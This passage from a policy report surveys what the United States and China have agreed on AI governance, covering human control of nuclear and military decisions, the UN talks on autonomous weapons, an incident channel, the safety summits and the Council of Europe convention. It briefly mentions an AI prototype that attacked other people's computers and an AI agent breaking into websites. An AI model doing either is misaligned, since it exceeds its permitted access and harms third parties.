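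Such rival clubs can also weaken the rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects several overlapping institutions, some open to all states and some restricted to a few. It warns that dissatisfied governments may then choose whichever forum suits them. A sensible division would leave limits on development to the states that can build or supply frontier AI, while incident reporting and shared benefits would be open to everyone.

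The Montreal Protocol also had a provision for countries that did not want to join a treaty they had not designed. Members could trade with a non-member that followed the same rules and reported the same data. An AI treaty could offer India chips on those terms without requiring India to sign.

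## Which of these obligations have the United States and China accepted so far?

The United States and China have not accepted any binding obligation written for frontier AI. The treaties on biological and chemical weapons already bind both of them when they use AI, but since 2023 they have agreed only to political statements, plans to talk and one spoken understanding about AI itself. They have gone furthest on keeping people in control of military force, which Amodei's ladder does not include.

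### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*, an American public radio report from KIOS. Both governments included the agreement in their written accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. But it is only a political statement, and neither government offered the other a way to check compliance.

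The Lima statement's wording covers the decision to fire but not the information that leads to it. If AI software wrongly reported incoming missiles and recommended a counterattack, a president with ten minutes to respond might follow the advice, and the launch would still be a human decision. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a much broader promise to keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions, but the Lima statement did not repeat that wording.

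In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution that called for human control and oversight of the whole command and communication system for nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not. In early December 2026, 75 states made a similar appeal at a UN conference on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

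Outsiders can hardly check such a promise, because no state will show a rival its nuclear command software. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could send launch orders if a nuclear strike had killed the country's leaders. The Western public learned of it only in 1993. Still, few leaders want to hand the decision to launch to a machine, so both governments have their own reasons to keep the promise.

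### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi reached a broader but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The only account comes from Scott Bessent, who described it on television the next day. Neither government has included it in a written statement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quoted passage does not mention military decisions.

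Bessent described the agreement in several ways in the same interview. He said people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover even one drone choosing a target. He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which would leave smaller ones to machines. The Straits Times reports that he also said no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved", which might let a machine choose every target once an officer had given the order to begin.

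"Involved" can mean anything from choosing each target to being able to call off an attack. If software recommends 180 targets and an officer spends 20 seconds approving each one, the officer has taken part in every decision but has had little chance to notice a mistake. An officer who launches a swarm of drones and then only watches has arguably been involved too.

The word "major" is also unclear. A missile strike on an airfield presumably qualifies, but a cyberattack that cuts off a city's power might not, nor might a hundred border drones each allowed to fire one shot. The word may be meant to exempt existing defences, such as the guns both navies use to fire automatically at incoming missiles because a crew would react too slowly. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* notes that the two governments still have to decide which operations count and how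 much human participation is enough. Neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Monitoring would be difficult even with good definitions, because the same drone can follow a pilot's commands or pick its own targets, depending on its software. Public information does not always establish how far people took part in a particular attack, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Observers also disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons are in use. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Experts cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* see no evidence yet that fully autonomous weapons are in use. Armies could keep sealed records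 of who approved each strike and open them after a disputed attack, but neither the United States nor China has offered to do so.

The understanding has not visibly changed American plans either. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Two Senate bills introduced in June to preserve human judgment in military AI have not passed.

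### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Diplomats in Geneva have been working on more precise wording under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 its 128 members, which include the United States and China, agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The agreement did not settle whether the text would become law.

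António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. In October, 163 states backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary guidelines and planned to spend five years drafting them, IBTimes UK reports. When the members met in November, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The conference therefore agreed to "develop" rules instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

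On 21 November, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the conference gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The convention's members decide by consensus, so the United States can still block a binding protocol.

China sounds more willing than the United States to accept limits on autonomous weapons, but the ban it has supported would cover few of them. In 2018 it told the Geneva talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition included only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started, so a drone with an off switch would still be allowed. In 2023 China abstained when a UN committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous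 Weapons*. The United States did not vote against the resolution that year.

Both countries also declined to sign the latest declaration on military AI outside the UN. A summit in A Coruña, Spain, ended on 5 February 2026 with 20 voluntary principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma".

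The United States had endorsed the modest texts of the two earlier summits. China endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023, although The Straits Times omits it from the endorsers of both. American votes at the UN have also shifted away from supporting such texts. Only North Korea and Russia opposed a 2024 committee resolution on military AI, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States was one of five states that voted against another resolution, which the Assembly adopted in December 2025 with 167 votes in favor. China neither opposed it nor abstained.

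### A channel for incidents

The two governments have been more open about AI incidents, which they first discussed alongside trade. After meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026, Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian site citing Deutsche Welle. After the summit in Washington that week, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry also announced plans for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, according to CBS News.

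Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit still ended without a formal AI agreement. In November Bessent said the two countries "are establishing" the channel, which suggests that it was not yet working. He also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. Such an exchange would be a small first step towards common testing, but it would not oblige either country to test anything.

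The published terms do not define an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks. A government is unlikely to report an attack it ordered, so the channel is likely to be most useful when an accident looks like an attack and the government responsible wants to explain it.

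Triolo adds that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no federal law requiring this, so the US government might learn of an accident too late to warn China.

Earlier dealings between the two countries are a reason for low expectations. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

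### Safety pledges from Bletchley to New Delhi

The United States and China have found it much easier to sign general pledges about AI safety. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, they joined 26 other countries and the EU in declaring that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration said that developers of such models had a strong responsibility to test them, but it did not require governments to make developers do so.

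The follow-up in Seoul in May 2024 came closer to an obligation. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, for example if it could greatly help someone make a biological weapon. The United States signed, but China attended without signing. Sixteen companies went further there and promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. One was Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models that Hugging Face later used to investigate the attack.

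In Paris in February 2025, the two countries reversed positions. About 60 governments, including China's, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that said much less about catastrophic risks, but the United States and Britain declined. In 2026 the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration, which 91 countries and organisations eventually supported, according to Sina's *《AI影响峰会宣言》签署* (2026).

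The United States and China have both endorsed three of the four declarations. The fourth, which the United States endorsed and China did not, had the most specific content about dangerous models. The New Delhi declaration was accepted by the most governments. Barrett found the same trade-off between strict terms and wide participation in climate treaties, where nearly every country joined the treaty that required no emissions cuts. None of the four declarations is binding, and none allows one government to inspect another.

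### The UN panel and the European convention

A shared scientific assessment would give governments a starting point for agreeing on thresholds. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss the panel's findings. The panel reviews existing research each year. It cannot inspect laboratories or set rules, and its mandate excludes military AI.

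Even so, the United States insisted on a recorded vote in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. It called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach" of the UN's powers. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay voting with the United States against them, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Uruguay, speaking for a group of developing countries and China, regretted the call for a vote and asked for international frameworks that give poorer countries a fair say.

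On paper, however, the United States is closer than China to joining a binding treaty on AI. In September 2024 the Biden administration signed the Framework Convention on AI of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, but China has not signed. The convention requires members to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people ways to complain. Members report to one another on what they have done, but there are no inspectors. The United States has not ratified the convention, so it is not bound by most of the convention's duties.

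Ratification would add little protection against the most serious risks. The convention does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each member can also choose how to deal with private companies. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. OpenAI's internal prototype might therefore have been exempt until it started attacking other people's computers.

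### What each government says and what it does

China presents itself as a supporter of global rules. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for testing based on risk, human control of AI and a larger role for the UN. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to be based in Shanghai.

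Much of this also serves China's interests. Its complaint about exclusive groups is partly about American chip controls, which Xi criticised in Lima as a "small yard" with "high fences". Supporting UN bodies that have no inspectors wins China goodwill among developing countries without exposing its secrets. But China has not offered to cap training, hold back open-weight models or admit foreign inspectors. Its binding checks on AI products at home are mostly about content. In September 2025, its army paraded uncrewed aircraft and armed robots through Beijing.

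The Trump administration openly rejects global governance of AI. Shortly before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). But at the White House, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control, which did not really support Trump's claim about China.

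American conduct is less hostile to cooperation than these statements suggest. The administration agreed to the incident channel and, if Bessent is right, to a limit on military AI. Frudd reports that after Shenzhen, Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Washington seems to object less to restraint than to forums where many countries vote. It also refused to join the 22 leaders' call in September, and the White House Accord contains no promise to China.

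American commitments have depended heavily on who is president. Biden's government signed the European convention and the Seoul statement, while Trump's declined to sign the Paris statement and voted against the UN panel. A Chinese negotiator would have good reason to ask for commitments that outlast a change of president. China has been more consistent, but its public commitments are so general that it is hard to say what would violate them.

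The table compares what both countries have accepted with the obligations that a serious agreement would include.

| Obligation | United States | China | Legal form | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make no biological or chemical weapons, with or without AI | Accepted | Accepted | Binding treaties that do not mention AI | Inspectors for chemical weapons only |
| Make companies stop their models from helping with such weapons | General duty only | General duty only | Binding, but names no AI safeguards | No inspections of AI companies |
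| Keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Accepted in 2022 and 2024 | Accepted in 2024 | Political statements | None |
| Keep people involved in major military actions | Accepted, according to Bessent | Publicly confirmed only human control of AI in general | Spoken understanding | None |
| Follow international rules on autonomous weapons | Accepts talks, opposes binding rules | Accepts talks, has proposed a narrow ban on use | Two-year UN mandate | None yet |
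| Test models by a common standard | Not accepted; expects to exchange practices | Not accepted | None | None |
| Warn the other country of serious incidents | Agreed in principle | Agreed in principle | Political agreement, with no published definition | None |
| Guard model weights and limit open release | Not accepted | Not accepted | None | None |
| Share safety research | General support only | General support only | Political declarations | None |
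| Limit the speed or scale of AI development | Refused | Not accepted | None | None |
| Let foreign inspectors check AI laboratories and data centres | Not accepted | Not accepted | None | None |
| Support general safety principles | Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi | Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi | Political declarations | None |
| Take part in the UN's scientific panel and dialogue | Voted against the panel | Supports both | General Assembly resolution, without duties to limit AI | None |
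| Protect human rights when using AI, under the European convention | Signed but not ratified | Not signed | Treaty that binds states once they ratify it and it is in force | Members' own reports; defence excluded |
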